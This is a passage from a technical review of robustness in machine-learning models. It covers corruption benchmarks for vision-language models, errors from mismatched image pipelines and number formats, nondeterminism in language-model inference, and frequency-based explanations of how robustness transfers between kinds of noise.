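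The last column is the Robustness Alignment Score (RAS), which also takes account of confidence. Let p be the probability that the model gives its chosen answer. Its mismatch C is 1 − p if the answer is right and p if it is wrong, so a confident error has a high mismatch. ΔC is the change in mismatch from the clean to the corrupted image, and ΔS is the change in entropy, a measure of how evenly the model spreads its probability over the options. The score is

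RAS = −ΔC − [ΔC]₊ [−ΔS]₊ − [ΔS]₊ [−ΔC]₊,

where [x]₊ is x if x is positive and zero otherwise. The second term penalises a model that becomes less reliable and more decisive. The third reduces the credit for an improvement that comes with more uncertainty.

Suppose a model assigns the right answer a probability of 0.9 on a clean image and 0.6 on a blurred one, with the rest spread evenly over the other options. Its answer is still correct, so its accuracy doesn't change, but the mismatch rises from 0.1 to 0.4. Entropy rises too, so neither penalty applies and the RAS is −0.3.

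Sui and colleagues emphasise this hidden loss of confidence, but it was small on average. Answers that were right both times had a mean RAS of −0.019, compared with −0.709 for answers that went from right to wrong. After weighting by how often each case occurred, answers that changed between right and wrong account for about four-fifths of the overall score. Ranking the 13 models by RAS also gives nearly the same order as ranking them by change in accuracy, and no model moves more than two places. Qwen2.5-VL has the highest accuracy on corrupted images and the worst RAS, but it also lost the most accuracy. As with relative mCE, a model that answers few questions correctly has less accuracy to lose.

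RAS is more useful for examining individual failures. For instance, Gemma3's confidence tended to rise on questions where corruption had turned a right answer into a lasting error. An application that refers low-confidence answers to a person would miss these errors.

### Scientific questions in BRUCE

Rehman and Shafique (2026), in *BRUCE*, tested seven vision-language models on chemistry and mathematics questions with images. They blurred, rotated or cropped the pictures or lowered their contrast, at four levels each. A separate test removed more and more of the image from one side. Their Robustness Corruption Index (RCI) is the average of four terms:

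- the relative loss of accuracy
- the change in calibration error, which measures how well confidence matches accuracy
- the loss of variety in the model's answers over the whole test
- the average severity of the failures that turned right answers into wrong ones, using a fixed weight for each type of failure

For models that don't report their confidence, the index averages the other three. The results on chemistry questions from the ScienceQA dataset were as follows.

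| Model | Clean accuracy | Accuracy on corrupted images | Mean RCI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 87.23% | 84.18% | 0.073 |
| InternVL2.5-8B | 85.11% | 84.04% | 0.065 |
| GPT-4.1 | 85.11% | 80.25% | 0.100 |
| ChemVLM-8B | 77.66% | 73.74% | 0.114 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 58.51% | 43.55% | 0.348 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 58.00% | 53.50% | 0.195 |
| LLaVA-NeXT | 39.36% | 39.36% | 0.182 |

Most models lost 5 points of accuracy or less, and ChemVLM's specialised chemistry training gave it no clear advantage. Corruption lowered GPT-4.1's accuracy by almost 5 points and did not change LLaVA-NeXT's, yet LLaVA-NeXT has the worse RCI. The index is therefore hard to interpret without the accuracy figures.

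The samples are also small. Most of the percentages fit a test of 94 questions, where each question counts for about one percentage point, though Gemini's round figures suggest that it answered a different number. On a harder set of chemistry questions, from an Indian entrance examination, the percentages fit a test of only 46 questions. No model scored above 22% on the clean images in this set, while guessing would give 25% on questions with four options and one right answer. Some models scored higher on corrupted images than on clean ones (17.80% compared with 13.04% for Qwen2.5-VL), but differences of this size could easily be chance.

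On the harder set, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0% on the clean images, 0.82% on the corrupted ones and 13.59% when parts of the image were missing. Rehman and Shafique reject an implementation error as the explanation for these results, partly because the zero recurred when they repeated the test with the same prompts and the same program for reading the answers, but a fault in either would also recur. Their formula for the relative loss of accuracy divides by the clean accuracy, so it is undefined when that accuracy is zero. Yet they report a mean RCI of 0.298 for this model, which would rank it as more robust than GPT-4.1 on these questions.

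## Errors caused by differences between training and deployment systems

Even a clean photograph can reach a network in slightly different forms, because the software in a phone or car rarely matches the software that prepared the training images. *Real World Robustness from Systematic Noise* (Wang, Li et al., 2021) introduced a test for this called ImageNet-S, which contains ImageNet pictures opened with three decoders and resized with six methods. *SysNoise* later extended the test to the rest of the process that turns an image file into an answer. It covers more than 20 vision models and a family of language models, on image classification, object detection, segmentation (labelling every pixel) and language tasks.

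### From image file to network input

A JPEG file describes each 8 by 8 block of an image as a mixture of wave patterns and stores a rounded strength for each pattern. The decoder recovers the value at position (m, n) by adding the patterns together:

f(m, n) = Σ Σ α(k) α(l) F(k, l) cos( (2m + 1)πk / 2N ) cos( (2n + 1)πl / 2N ).

Here F(k, l) is the strength of a pattern, N is 8, and α is a constant that depends only on the pattern. This sum, the inverse discrete cosine transform, takes up most of the decoding time, so some libraries use a faster version that is slightly less accurate. If the exact sum is 100.49 and the fast version gives 100.51, one decoder rounds to 100 and the other to 101.

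Next, the software resizes the image to the size the network expects. Nearest-neighbour resizing copies the closest original pixel. Bilinear resizing takes a weighted average of nearby pixels, and bicubic resizing fits a smooth surface to a larger neighbourhood. Libraries also implement the same method differently. Suppose a program shrinks a row of four pixels with values 200, 0, 0 and 200 to a single pixel. Two widely used Python libraries, OpenCV and Pillow, give these results:

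| Method | OpenCV | Pillow |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbour | 200 | 0 |
| Bilinear | 0 | 83 |

When a row of four pixels is reduced to one by nearest-neighbour resizing, OpenCV copies the first pixel and Pillow copies the third. With bilinear resizing, OpenCV averages only the two middle pixels, while Pillow includes all four because it widens its window when shrinking an image. Wang and colleagues used nearest-neighbour resizing to shrink an artificial 6 by 6 pattern to 3 by 3, and the result was completely black in Pillow and completely white in OpenCV. Their statement that system noise changes a pixel by at most one step can be true only of decoding.

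Many video chips store brightness (Y) separately from colour (U and V), while most networks take red, green and blue values as input. Converting between the two formats rounds the values. A pixel with red, green and blue values of 100, 150 and 200 becomes Y = 137, U = 157 and V = 102 under a common television standard. Converting it back gives 99, 151 and 199. These errors are larger in formats such as NV12, which saves memory by storing one pair of colour values for every four pixels.

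### Inside the network and after it

A pooling layer shrinks the network's internal grid of values by moving a small window across it and keeping the largest value in each position. For a grid of width W, a window of width K, padding P on each side and a step S, the output width is

O = ⌊(W − K + 2P) / S⌋ + 1.

A pooling layer with kernel size K, padding P and stride S turns a grid W values wide into one that is ⌊(W + 2P − K)/S⌋ + 1 values wide. The brackets mean rounding down, but some hardware rounds up. A standard ResNet pools a grid 112 values wide with K = 3, P = 1 and S = 2. The division gives 55.5, so the output is 56 wide if the system rounds down and 57 wide if it rounds up. The extra row and column carry through the later layers and make the final grid 8 by 8 instead of 7 by 7. The network then averages over 64 positions instead of the 49 used in training.

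Detection and segmentation networks also enlarge their internal feature maps to combine coarse and fine information. Enlarging the row 10, 20 to twice its length gives 10, 10, 20, 20 with nearest-neighbour interpolation and 10, 12.5, 17.5, 20 with bilinear interpolation. A network trained with nearest-neighbour interpolation may do worse when deployed with bilinear interpolation.

Number precision can also change at this stage. To convert a value x to an 8-bit integer (INT8), the software divides by a scale s, rounds, adds an offset z and clips the result to the range from −128 to 127. It recovers an approximate value by subtracting the offset and multiplying by the scale. With s = 0.05 and z = 0, the value 1.23 becomes 25 and comes back as 1.25. The value 8 becomes 160, which is clipped to 127 and comes back as 6.35.

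The last step in a detector is to convert its outputs into boxes around objects. Some implementations subtract one pixel when they calculate a box's right and bottom edges, and others don't. Subtracting the pixel shrinks an otherwise perfect 10-by-10-pixel box to 9 by 9, which covers only 81% of the correct area, compared with 98% for a 100-by-100-pixel box. The usual detection score, mean average precision (mAP), depends on how closely the predicted boxes overlap the correct ones, so the error lowers the score most for small objects.

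### What each difference costs

*SysNoise* trained each vision model with one fixed pipeline and then changed one stage at a time. The following table shows how many percentage points ImageNet accuracy fell after each change, using the worst result where a stage had several options. MCUNet is a tiny network for microcontrollers, and ViT and Swin are transformers, which compare patches of an image with one another.

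| Network | Original accuracy | Decoding | Resizing | Colour | INT8 | Pooling | All combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCUNet | 63.40% | 0.42 | 9.31 | 0.20 | 0.04 | – | 9.97 |
| ResNet-18 | 69.96% | 1.03 | 2.05 | 0.13 | 0.20 | 2.40 | 4.97 |
| ResNet-50 | 76.39% | 0.98 | 1.69 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 1.24 | 3.95 |
| MobileNetV2 | 73.12% | 1.39 | 2.43 | 0.07 | 0.77 | – | 5.03 |
| EfficientNet-B4 | 83.43% | 0.30 | 0.93 | 0.17 | 0.26 | – | 2.32 |
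| ViT-Base | 84.63% | 0.62 | 0.74 | 0.93 | 1.12 | – | 2.89 |
| Swin-Base | 83.54% | 0.30 | 1.27 | 0.97 | 0.55 | – | 3.59 |

No network lost more than 0.05 points when switched from 32-bit to 16-bit floating-point numbers. Larger networks generally lost less than smaller ones in the same family. The transformers were an exception for colour conversion, where every Swin network lost about a point.

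Some of the accuracy loss attributed to decoding may come from resizing. In ImageNet-S, each of thirteen ordinary networks had almost the same accuracy with the Pillow, OpenCV and FFmpeg decoders, differing by at most 0.04 points, but scored 0.7 to 2 points higher with NVIDIA's DALI library. Wang and colleagues state that they trained these networks with Pillow. However, the four MobileNetV2 scores under DALI are identical to those in *SysNoise*, which used DALI for both decoding and resizing during training. Replacing DALI may therefore have changed the resizing as well. The detection results support this, because *SysNoise* prepared those training images with Pillow's resizing, and changing the decoder then lowered mAP by at most 0.04.

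How much accuracy a model loses when images are resized differently in deployment depends heavily on its training pipeline. Wang and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 with Pillow's bilinear method, and it reached 76.57% on images resized the same way. When the images were resized with OpenCV's nearest-neighbour method instead, accuracy fell 4.5 points to 72.09%. The ResNet-50 trained with DALI lost at most 1.69 points across up to eleven resizing methods.

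Tang and colleagues used ImageNet-S to rank network designs by how little their accuracy varied across decoders and resizing methods. EfficientNet-B4 came first, and ResNeXt-101, the most accurate design on clean images, came fourth. As with the relative corruption error, a network can do well on this measure by being equally inaccurate with every decoder and resizing method, so the ranking is useful only alongside accuracy.

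Detection and segmentation have more stages at which the systems can differ. The next table gives losses in mAP for the two detectors, Faster R-CNN and RetinaNet, and in mean intersection over union (mIoU) for the two segmentation networks. mIoU measures how much the predicted regions overlap with the correct ones.

| Network | Original score | Resizing | Upsampling | Pooling | Box edges | All combined |
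|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN, ResNet-50 | 37.36 mAP | 3.15 | 1.66 | 3.14 | 2.39 | 10.67 |
| RetinaNet, ResNet-50 | 36.59 mAP | 2.78 | 0.69 | 3.12 | 3.00 | 8.93 |
| DeepLabV3, ResNet-50 | 78.05 mIoU | 0.04 | 3.06 | 4.02 | – | 4.51 |
| U-Net | 61.98 mIoU | 0.06 | 2.74 | – | – | 2.85 |

Together, these differences lowered Faster R-CNN's score by more than a quarter. *SysNoise* also includes a preliminary test of two text-to-speech models, in which the largest single error came from different implementations of the Fourier transform that splits sound into frequencies.

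### How the losses combine

Converting ResNet-50 to INT8 lowered its accuracy by 0.06 points when nothing else changed, but by 1.09 points when *SysNoise* added the conversion to the other differences. A plausible reason is that the other differences had already moved many images close to a boundary between classes, where a small rounding error can change the predicted class. A team that tests quantisation only with its original image pipeline could therefore greatly underestimate how much accuracy it will lose in deployment.

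ResNet-50's individual losses in the table add up to 4.06 points, slightly more than the combined loss of 3.95. If INT8 causes a larger loss when combined with other differences, some of those differences must cause smaller losses, and the share assigned to each depends on the order in which the tester adds them. For Faster R-CNN, the sum of the individual losses is also close to the combined loss. For DeepLabV3, the pooling and upsampling losses add up to 7.08 points separately but are no more than 4.51 points together, so the two differences must largely affect the same pixels. MCUNet's combined loss comes almost entirely from its worst resizing method.

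### Mix training

Mix training exposes a network to several pipelines by preparing the images for each training step with a decoder or resizing method chosen at random from a list. The network's design and the training objective stay the same.

Wang and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 with each of six resizing methods and another with a mixture of all six, then tested every network on all six.

| Training method | Accuracy with the same method | Lowest accuracy | Mean accuracy | Standard deviation |
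|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pillow bilinear | 76.57% | 72.09% | 74.46% | 2.02 |
| Pillow nearest | 75.99% | 74.87% | 75.74% | 0.46 |
| Pillow bicubic | 76.60% | 72.83% | 74.85% | 1.68 |
| OpenCV nearest | 76.09% | 74.82% | 75.83% | 0.57 |
| OpenCV bilinear | 76.68% | 75.25% | 75.99% | 0.63 |
| OpenCV bicubic | 74.82% | 72.81% | 74.84% | 1.62 |
| Mixture | – | 75.79% | 76.16% | 0.27 |

Compared with training on Pillow's bilinear method, the mixture raised the lowest accuracy by 3.7 points but slightly reduced accuracy on images resized with that method, from 76.57% to 76.15%. Training with OpenCV's bilinear method alone would have achieved most of the improvement, since that network's accuracy never fell below 75.25%.

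Wang and colleagues observe that a network usually does best when tested with the resizing method used in training. The network trained with OpenCV's bicubic method was an exception, scoring 74.82% with that method but 76.51% with Pillow's. Pillow's wider window suppresses the jagged patterns that appear when a program skips pixels, which may make its images easier to classify. Using the same method in training and deployment therefore does not make up for a poor resizing method.

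Networks trained with a single decoder had standard deviations in accuracy between 0.36 and 0.66 points across Pillow, OpenCV and FFmpeg. Mix training reduced the standard deviation to 0.065 points and had the highest mean accuracy, 76.49%.

In these decoder results, however, the network trained with Pillow scored 1.1 points lower with FFmpeg than with Pillow, although the three decoders had been almost indistinguishable in the earlier test. An appendix to *SysNoise* gives exactly the same scores but lists a neural-network decoder in place of FFmpeg. At least one of the two tables must be mislabelled or wrong, so the resizing results are better evidence for mix training.

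Both experiments tested only decoders and resizing methods that the mixture included, so they do not show how a network would perform with a new phone's software. Neither paper reports mixing pooling rules or colour conversions in the same way. *SysNoise* also found that adversarial training, data augmentation and adapting the network at test time gave at best limited protection against system noise.

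### Whether matching the pipelines solves the problem

Most of these losses are small, and a team can avoid them by using the same operations in training and deployment. *SysNoise* found that a ResNet-18's accuracy changed by less than 0.0001% across several runs with fixed software versions, so the losses come from identifiable choices rather than chance. The phone experiment described earlier also found no evidence that processors were a significant cause of disagreement when every phone ran the same image files.

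The combined figures are also for a worst case, in which the deployed system differs from the training system at every stage, often in the most harmful way. An engineer who knows that the target rounds up in its pooling layers can train the network with that rule from the start.

Engineers cannot always match the training and deployment pipelines. *SysNoise* points out that many hardware vendors supply closed implementations, particularly for the final processing of bounding boxes, and that these often give different results. A device may not support Pillow, or its decoder may produce only NV12 images. One model may also have to run on many devices, and training a separate version for each would be expensive. If a team cannot read a vendor's code, it can run a few thousand images through the device and compare the results with those from training.

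Even a loss of two or three points can cancel the benefit of a better model. EfficientNet-B4 is 1.4 points more accurate than EfficientNet-B3 but needs 2.3 times as much computation. When all the differences between the training and deployment systems are combined, B4's accuracy falls to 81.11%, below B3's original 82.03%. Matching the pipelines is better for a single, well-documented target, because mix training gives up a little accuracy to prepare the model for systems it will never run on, but mix training makes more sense if many manufacturers will install the model.

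ImageNet-S and *SysNoise* also measure only changes in accuracy, so, as with the phones, predictions may change on a larger share of images than their results suggest.

### Bit errors and mathematical proofs

Hardware can also corrupt a network's numbers directly. Running a chip at low voltage saves energy but can flip stored bits. *SysNoise* cites a 2021 study of this effect by Stutz and colleagues. The damage depends on which bit flips. In an 8-bit integer, flipping the lowest bit of 5 gives 4, but flipping the highest gives −123. In a 32-bit floating-point number, flipping the highest bit of the exponent turns 0.5 into about 1.7 × 10³⁸. Using the same image pipeline in training and deployment does not prevent these errors.

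Rounding can undermine a mathematical proof of robustness. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, 16,777,216 + 1 gives 16,777,216, because the format has no room for the extra digit. If a network then subtracts 16,777,216, it gets 0 instead of 1. A verifier that uses exact arithmetic could therefore guarantee a margin of 1 between two classes that tie when the network runs. *SysNoise* cites a 2021 paper by Jia and Rinard, who argued that practically reliable verification has to model floating-point computations accurately. One way to do this is to prove a margin larger than the largest possible rounding error. Such a proof covers one number format, so converting the network to INT8 afterwards would require a new proof.

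### Number formats in language models

Early measurements suggested that changes in numerical precision had little effect on language models' accuracy. *SysNoise* tested Meta's OPT models at sizes from 125 million to 30 billion parameters on four datasets. Accuracy differed from the 32-bit results by at most 0.16 points in 16-bit floating point and 0.48 points in INT8, and was sometimes higher.

On those datasets, a model chooses between given answers or predicts a final word. To write a long answer, a model chooses one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and each token becomes part of the input for the next choice. If a change in the system had a 0.1% chance of altering each token, a 1,000-token answer would have a 63% chance of changing somewhere.

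*Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant* (Du, Khan and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this happens by comparing two 16-bit formats on the same graphics processor (GPU). FP16 has 10 fraction bits and 5 exponent bits, while BF16 has 7 fraction bits and 8 exponent bits, so BF16 covers a wider range with less precision. The models used greedy decoding, which always selects the token with the highest logit and involves no deliberate randomness.

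From 49% to 100% of the answers differed between the formats, depending on the model and task. Repeating a run in the same format gave identical answers. When both runs used 32-bit arithmetic and weights, all the answers agreed.

A small change in the logits alters which token is chosen only when the top two are nearly tied. Suppose "know" has a logit of 12.31 and "have" has 12.30. If a change of format lowers the first by 0.01 and raises the second by 0.01, "have" is chosen instead. In general, the choice switches to the second token if its logit rises relative to the first by more than the original gap.

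Du and colleagues traced 59 pairs of diverging answers to school mathematics problems from the 1.1-billion-parameter model TinyLlama. Where the answers split, the median gap between the top two logits was about 0.00001, and in 30 cases the two were exactly equal in BF16. The median gap was 5.9 in comparable answers that agreed. The rounding error accumulated in earlier layers was about the same in both groups.

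Many of the changes were harmless. On a programming test, Qwen2.5-3B wrote identical text in BF16 and FP16 for only 26.2% of the problems, but the programs gave the same pass or fail result for 97.6%. The choice of format affected correctness more often when the same model attempted 100 mathematics problems. It solved 27 in BF16 and 28 in FP16, but 9 were solved only in BF16 and 10 only in FP16. With a different model and its normal prompt format, 2% of the answers switched between right and wrong. These samples are too small to show how the rate of such switches depends on a model's ability.

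Du and colleagues also tested a partial remedy, which repeats the network's last calculation in 32-bit arithmetic whenever the gap between the top two logits is below 0.001. This raised TinyLlama's exact agreement on the mathematics problems from 41% to 63% and slowed the model by less than 4%. Repeating the calculation for every token gave only 60% agreement, because it also altered choices that had been the same in both formats. The benefit vanished when the model processed eight or more requests together, and almost vanished when every linear layer used 8-bit floating-point numbers. In both cases, errors from earlier layers were too large for the repeated calculation to correct.

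### Batch size and the order of addition

Even with a fixed number format, a sum can depend on the order of addition. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of adding 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1 in BF16. The next number after 1 that BF16 can represent is 1.0078. Adding the two small numbers first gives about 0.0043, which is enough to round the total up to 1.0078. Adding 0.0016 to 1 first gives 1 after rounding, and then adding 0.0027 also gives 1.

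Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that repeating the same large matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a GPU gives exactly the same result every time. The common explanation that results vary between runs because a GPU adds thousands of numbers in parallel, and its processors finish in an unpredictable order, is therefore incomplete.

In a passage quoted by Willison (2025), the post explains that a server groups requests into batches whose size varies with the number of users. Software libraries divide the additions differently for different batch sizes. Each calculation is repeatable, but a user can't control which other requests arrive at the same time. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026), which argues against making language models deterministic, also describes how batch size changes the order of addition, and lists GPU models, drivers and library updates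 as other causes.

Adding numbers in the same order for every batch size fixes the problem but makes the software somewhat slower. A forum summary of *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* describes a test in which 1,000 runs of one prompt produced 80 different answers with standard software and a single answer with the modified version.

Yuan and colleagues measured the effect on test scores by running four models with greedy decoding under twelve configurations, which combined two types of GPU, two or four GPUs, and three batch sizes. The table gives the standard deviation of accuracy across the configurations, in percentage points. AIME'24 has 30 competition mathematics problems and MATH500 has 500 problems. The first two models are reasoning models, which write long chains of intermediate steps.

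| Model | AIME'24, BF16 | AIME'24, FP16 | AIME'24, 32-bit | MATH500, BF16 | MATH500, 32-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 9.15 | 5.74 | 0 | 1.04 | 0.12 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 4.60 | 6.00 | 0 | 1.59 | 0.23 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 1.71 | 0 | 0 | 0.83 | 0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1.92 | 1.30 | 0 | 0.94 | 0.13 |

The highest standard deviation, 9.15 points, amounts to fewer than three AIME problems, since each is worth 3.3 points. The same model's standard deviation on MATH500 was about one point. Its answers varied much more than its scores. More than 90% of its MATH500 answers diverged between configurations in BF16, compared with 2.2% in 32-bit arithmetic.

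Averaging over several randomly sampled answers reduces the problem. For the first model in the table, the standard deviation on AIME'24 across six configurations in BF16 fell from 1.72 points with 16 samples per problem to 0.37 with 64. Yuan and colleagues attribute this variation largely to limited precision. But with 32-bit arithmetic the standard deviation was still 1.18 points with 16 samples and 0.74 with 64, so ordinary sampling probably accounts for much of it. They recommend taking many samples and reporting error bars, or using 32-bit arithmetic when generating only one greedy answer per problem.

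Running inference entirely in 32-bit arithmetic takes roughly twice as much memory and time as running it in BF16. Yuan and colleagues propose an alternative, LayerCast, which stores weights in BF16 and converts them to 32-bit numbers just before each calculation. With LayerCast, fewer than 3.4% of answers diverged, and memory use was 34% lower than with full 32-bit inference. Yuan and colleagues tested models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, and Du and colleagues tested none larger than about 12 billion, so these divergence rates may not hold for much larger models.

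### One language model on several platforms

Commercial language models often run on more than one kind of hardware. Anthropic, for example, serves Claude on Amazon's Trainium chips, NVIDIA GPUs and Google's TPUs (InfoQ, 2025). Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes bugs that intermittently degraded Claude's responses in 2025. These bugs had different effects on different platforms (InfoQ, 2025).

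One bug sent requests to the wrong servers and affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 in its worst hour. Another, a wrong setting on the TPU servers, corrupted the output of three models for between four days and just over a week, depending on the model. A third bug, in the compiler that translates a model's calculations into instructions for the TPU, affected the step that finds the most likely tokens and disrupted requests to Claude Haiku 3.5 for almost two weeks.

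Engineers could correct these mistakes, unlike the rounding differences between number formats. But the symptoms varied across platforms, which made the causes hard to trace, and a test on only one platform could have missed both TPU faults.

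## Whether robustness to one kind of noise carries over to another

Testing a network under every kind of noise takes a lot of computation, so it would help if a good score on one test predicted good scores on the others. Tang and colleagues checked this for 49 network designs. They trained each on ImageNet for 100 epochs with the same data augmentation and ranked them by robustness to each kind of noise.

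### Rankings of 49 architectures

These are the five best designs on clean images and under adversarial noise (AutoAttack), natural noise (ImageNet-C) and system noise (ImageNet-S).

| Rank | Clean images | AutoAttack | ImageNet-C | ImageNet-S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | ResNeXt-101 | ViTAE-S | ResNeXt-101 | EfficientNet-B4 |
| 2 | WideResNet-101 | ViT-B/32 | WideResNet-101 | DenseNet-201 |
| 3 | RegNetX-6400M | DeiT-B | ResNet-152 | ResNeXt-50 |
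| 4 | ResNet-152 | ViT-B/16 | ResNet-101 | ResNeXt-101 |
| 5 | Swin-B | ViTAE-T | RepVGG-B3 | ResNet-152 |

The five designs in the AutoAttack column are all transformers, and none of them appears in any other column. The ImageNet-C and ImageNet-S columns contain only convolutional networks (CNNs), which slide small filters across the image. These two columns share two designs, and the ImageNet-C column shares three with the clean ranking.

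All 49 networks in the AutoAttack column are easy to fool, because Tang and colleagues had not adversarially trained any of them. Their l-infinity attacks used budgets of 0.5/255, 2/255 and 8/255, and they do not state which one the AutoAttack ranking uses. ViT-B/16 ranks fourth in that column. On their worst-case score, which combines all the attacks, it kept 22.3% of its correct answers at the smallest budgets, 0.06% at the middle ones and none at the largest. Its clean accuracy was 66.7%, so even at the smallest budgets it classified only about 15% of all test images correctly.

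The ranking of models also changes with the attack and its settings. DeiT is more robust than ResNeXt to PGD at 0.5/255 but less robust at 2/255, and ViT is more robust than ResNet to AutoAttack but not to FGSM. From EfficientNet-B0 to B4, robustness to PGD rises under an l2 limit and falls under an l-infinity limit.

Identical training also favours some designs. Transformers usually need heavy data augmentation, which the shared setup left out. Using the usual transformer training recipe raised ViT-B/16's clean accuracy from 66.7% to 75.1% and its ImageNet-C score from 30.0 to 41.5, about the same as the 41.4 that ResNet-50 scored with the plainer training. When both were pretrained on ImageNet-21K, a collection of 14 million images, ViT-B/16 scored 50.2 on ImageNet-C and ResNet-50 scored 42.7. The advantage of CNNs on corrupted images therefore depends on how the networks were trained.

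Tang and colleagues define the ImageNet-C score as 1 minus mCE. By that definition, ResNet-50 would score about 23%, because Hendrycks and Dietterich report an mCE of 76.7% for it. Its average accuracy on corrupted images was about 39%, so the scores Tang and colleagues report may be plain accuracy.

### From errors in noise to adversarial examples

There is a geometric reason to expect some transfer between random and adversarial noise. Suppose the border between two classes is flat near an image and lies at an l2 distance d. Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ in every colour value then pushes the image across the border with probability

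Φ(−d/σ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Only the part of the noise that points straight at the border matters, and this part also has standard deviation σ.

If noise with σ = 0.1 produces errors on 1% of the noisy copies of a CIFAR-10 image, the border is at a distance of 0.23 from the clean image. The noise has a typical length of 0.1 × √3,072, or 5.5, so the nearest error is about 24 times closer to the clean image than a typical noisy copy is. *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (Ford and colleagues, 2019) covers this connection. In *Adversarial and Natural Perturbations for General Robustness*, Gulshad, Metzen and Smeulders (2020) summarise its conclusion as a recommendation to make networks robust to both kinds of disturbance.

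The formula also shows why the transfer is uneven. Reducing the error rate under noise from 10% to 1% moves the border only from 0.13 to 0.23. Moving it to 0.5, the l2 budget on RobustBench, would require an error rate below one in three million noisy copies. Training on noise can therefore remove nearly all errors under noise and still leave adversarial examples close by, whereas pushing the border outwards also removes almost all the errors under noise. This matches Zhang and colleagues' results in the opening section. The distances are only rough because real borders are curved.

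This argument does not extend to fog, which makes a large, particular change to an image. Ford and colleagues found that adversarial training and training on Gaussian noise both made CIFAR-10 networks more robust to every type of noise and many types of blur, but less robust to fog and changes in contrast. Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019) set out to explain this pattern in *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*.

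### Fourier heat maps

An image can be written as a sum of wave patterns, much as a JPEG file describes each of its blocks. Low-frequency waves change slowly across the picture, like a gradual brightening from left to right. High-frequency waves alternate between neighbouring pixels and carry fine detail. A Fourier heat map shows how sensitive a network is to each frequency:

1. Choose a frequency and make a wave pattern U with an l2 length of 1.
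2. Add it to each colour channel of a test image X, giving X + rvU, where v is a fixed strength and r is randomly 1 or −1.
3. Repeat this for many test images and record the network's error rate.
4. Use the error rate to colour one cell of a grid that has the lowest frequencies at its centre.
5. Do the same for every other frequency.

Yin and colleagues did this for CIFAR-10 with a strength of 4 and 1,000 test images. The ordinary network made many errors at all but the lowest frequencies. Adversarial training and Gaussian noise training greatly reduced errors at high frequencies but increased them at the lowest. In a separate test with noise of l2 length 8 confined to a narrow band of the lowest frequencies, the ordinary network's error rate was less than half that of either of the other two networks.

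The next table gives their accuracy on CIFAR-10-C, the CIFAR-10 version of ImageNet-C, averaged over five severities. The mCE here uses the ordinary network as the baseline instead of AlexNet. AutoAugment applies a learned mixture of image transformations. Yin and colleagues removed its brightness and contrast changes because the test also includes them.

| Test images | Ordinary | Gaussian noise training | Adversarial training | AutoAugment |
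|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 96.3% | 93.7% | 87.3% | 96.9% |
| Shot noise | 67.7% | 92.3% | 82.8% | 78.3% |
| Gaussian blur | 72.7% | 79.1% | 82.1% | 88.4% |
| Motion blur | 80.8% | 77.2% | 80.5% | 84.9% |
| Fog | 90.0% | 71.9% | 72.6% | 94.6% |
| Contrast | 82.3% | 57.0% | 77.0% | 95.3% |
| Average of all corruptions | 77.3% | 82.9% | 81.0% | 86.1% |
| mCE | 100% | 98% | 108% | 64% |

Their explanation starts from the fact that natural images contain much more low-frequency than high-frequency content. Gaussian noise is spread evenly over all frequencies, so it drowns out fine detail first. A network trained on such noise learns to ignore fine detail and rely on broad patterns. Blur removes mainly fine detail, so it does little harm to this network, but fog and contrast changes alter the broad patterns it relies on. Adversarial training has a similar effect, presumably because a small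 perturbation can overwhelm faint detail more easily than strong broad patterns.

To classify corruptions by frequency, Yin and colleagues measured the change that a corruption C makes to an image and calculated the share of its energy at high frequencies:

‖H(C(X) − X)‖² / ‖C(X) − X‖².

H is a filter that keeps only high frequencies. The two training methods tended to help more against corruptions with a larger high-frequency share.

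They also tested the explanation by putting a filter in front of a network and training the network on the filtered images. A filter that removed high frequencies raised accuracy from 72.7% to 89.3% on Gaussian blur and from 67.7% to 74.5% on shot noise, but lowered it from 90.0% to 81.9% on fog. A filter that removed low frequencies lowered accuracy to 53.7% on shot noise but only to 88.1% on fog. Changing which frequencies the network can use therefore produces much of the same trade-off, even without noise or attacks in training.

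Adversarial training and Gaussian noise training each lowered accuracy on foggy images by 17 or 18 points, well beyond their losses on clean images. The evidence of harm is weaker for contrast. Gaussian noise training lowered accuracy on low-contrast images by 25 points and on clean images by less than 3, but adversarial training lowered accuracy by about 5 points on low-contrast images and 9 on clean ones, so its general loss of accuracy could account for the whole effect.

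Adversarial training also raised average accuracy on corrupted images by almost 4 points but made mCE worse. mCE divides the error on each corruption by the ordinary network's error, so added errors count for more on corruptions where the ordinary network makes few. On brightened images, for example, the error rate rose from 5.1% to 13.0%, which gives a corruption error of 255%. A paper could therefore report that adversarial training helps or hurts on the same 15 corruptions, depending on the measure.

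### Training on fog-like noise

If frequency were the whole explanation, training on low-frequency noise should protect a network against fog. Yin and colleagues measured how strongly fog changes each frequency and generated random noise with the same typical strength at each one:

fog noise = Σ nᵢⱼ Uᵢⱼ, with each nᵢⱼ drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation σᵢⱼ.

Here Uᵢⱼ is the wave pattern for one frequency, and σᵢⱼ matches fog's strength at that frequency. The network trained on this noise became more robust to low-frequency waves, but it was worse on fog at every severity.

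| Fog severity | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 96.1% | 94.8% | 94.0% | 90.7% | 74.3% |
| Fog noise training | 90.9% | 87.3% | 81.2% | 71.8% | 46.3% |

Yin and colleagues suggest that a network can easily learn to ignore high frequencies but not low ones, because most of the useful information in an image is at low frequencies. Another possible reason is that the noise matches fog only in its strength at each frequency. Fog also reduces the contrast of the scene behind it, which added random noise does not do.

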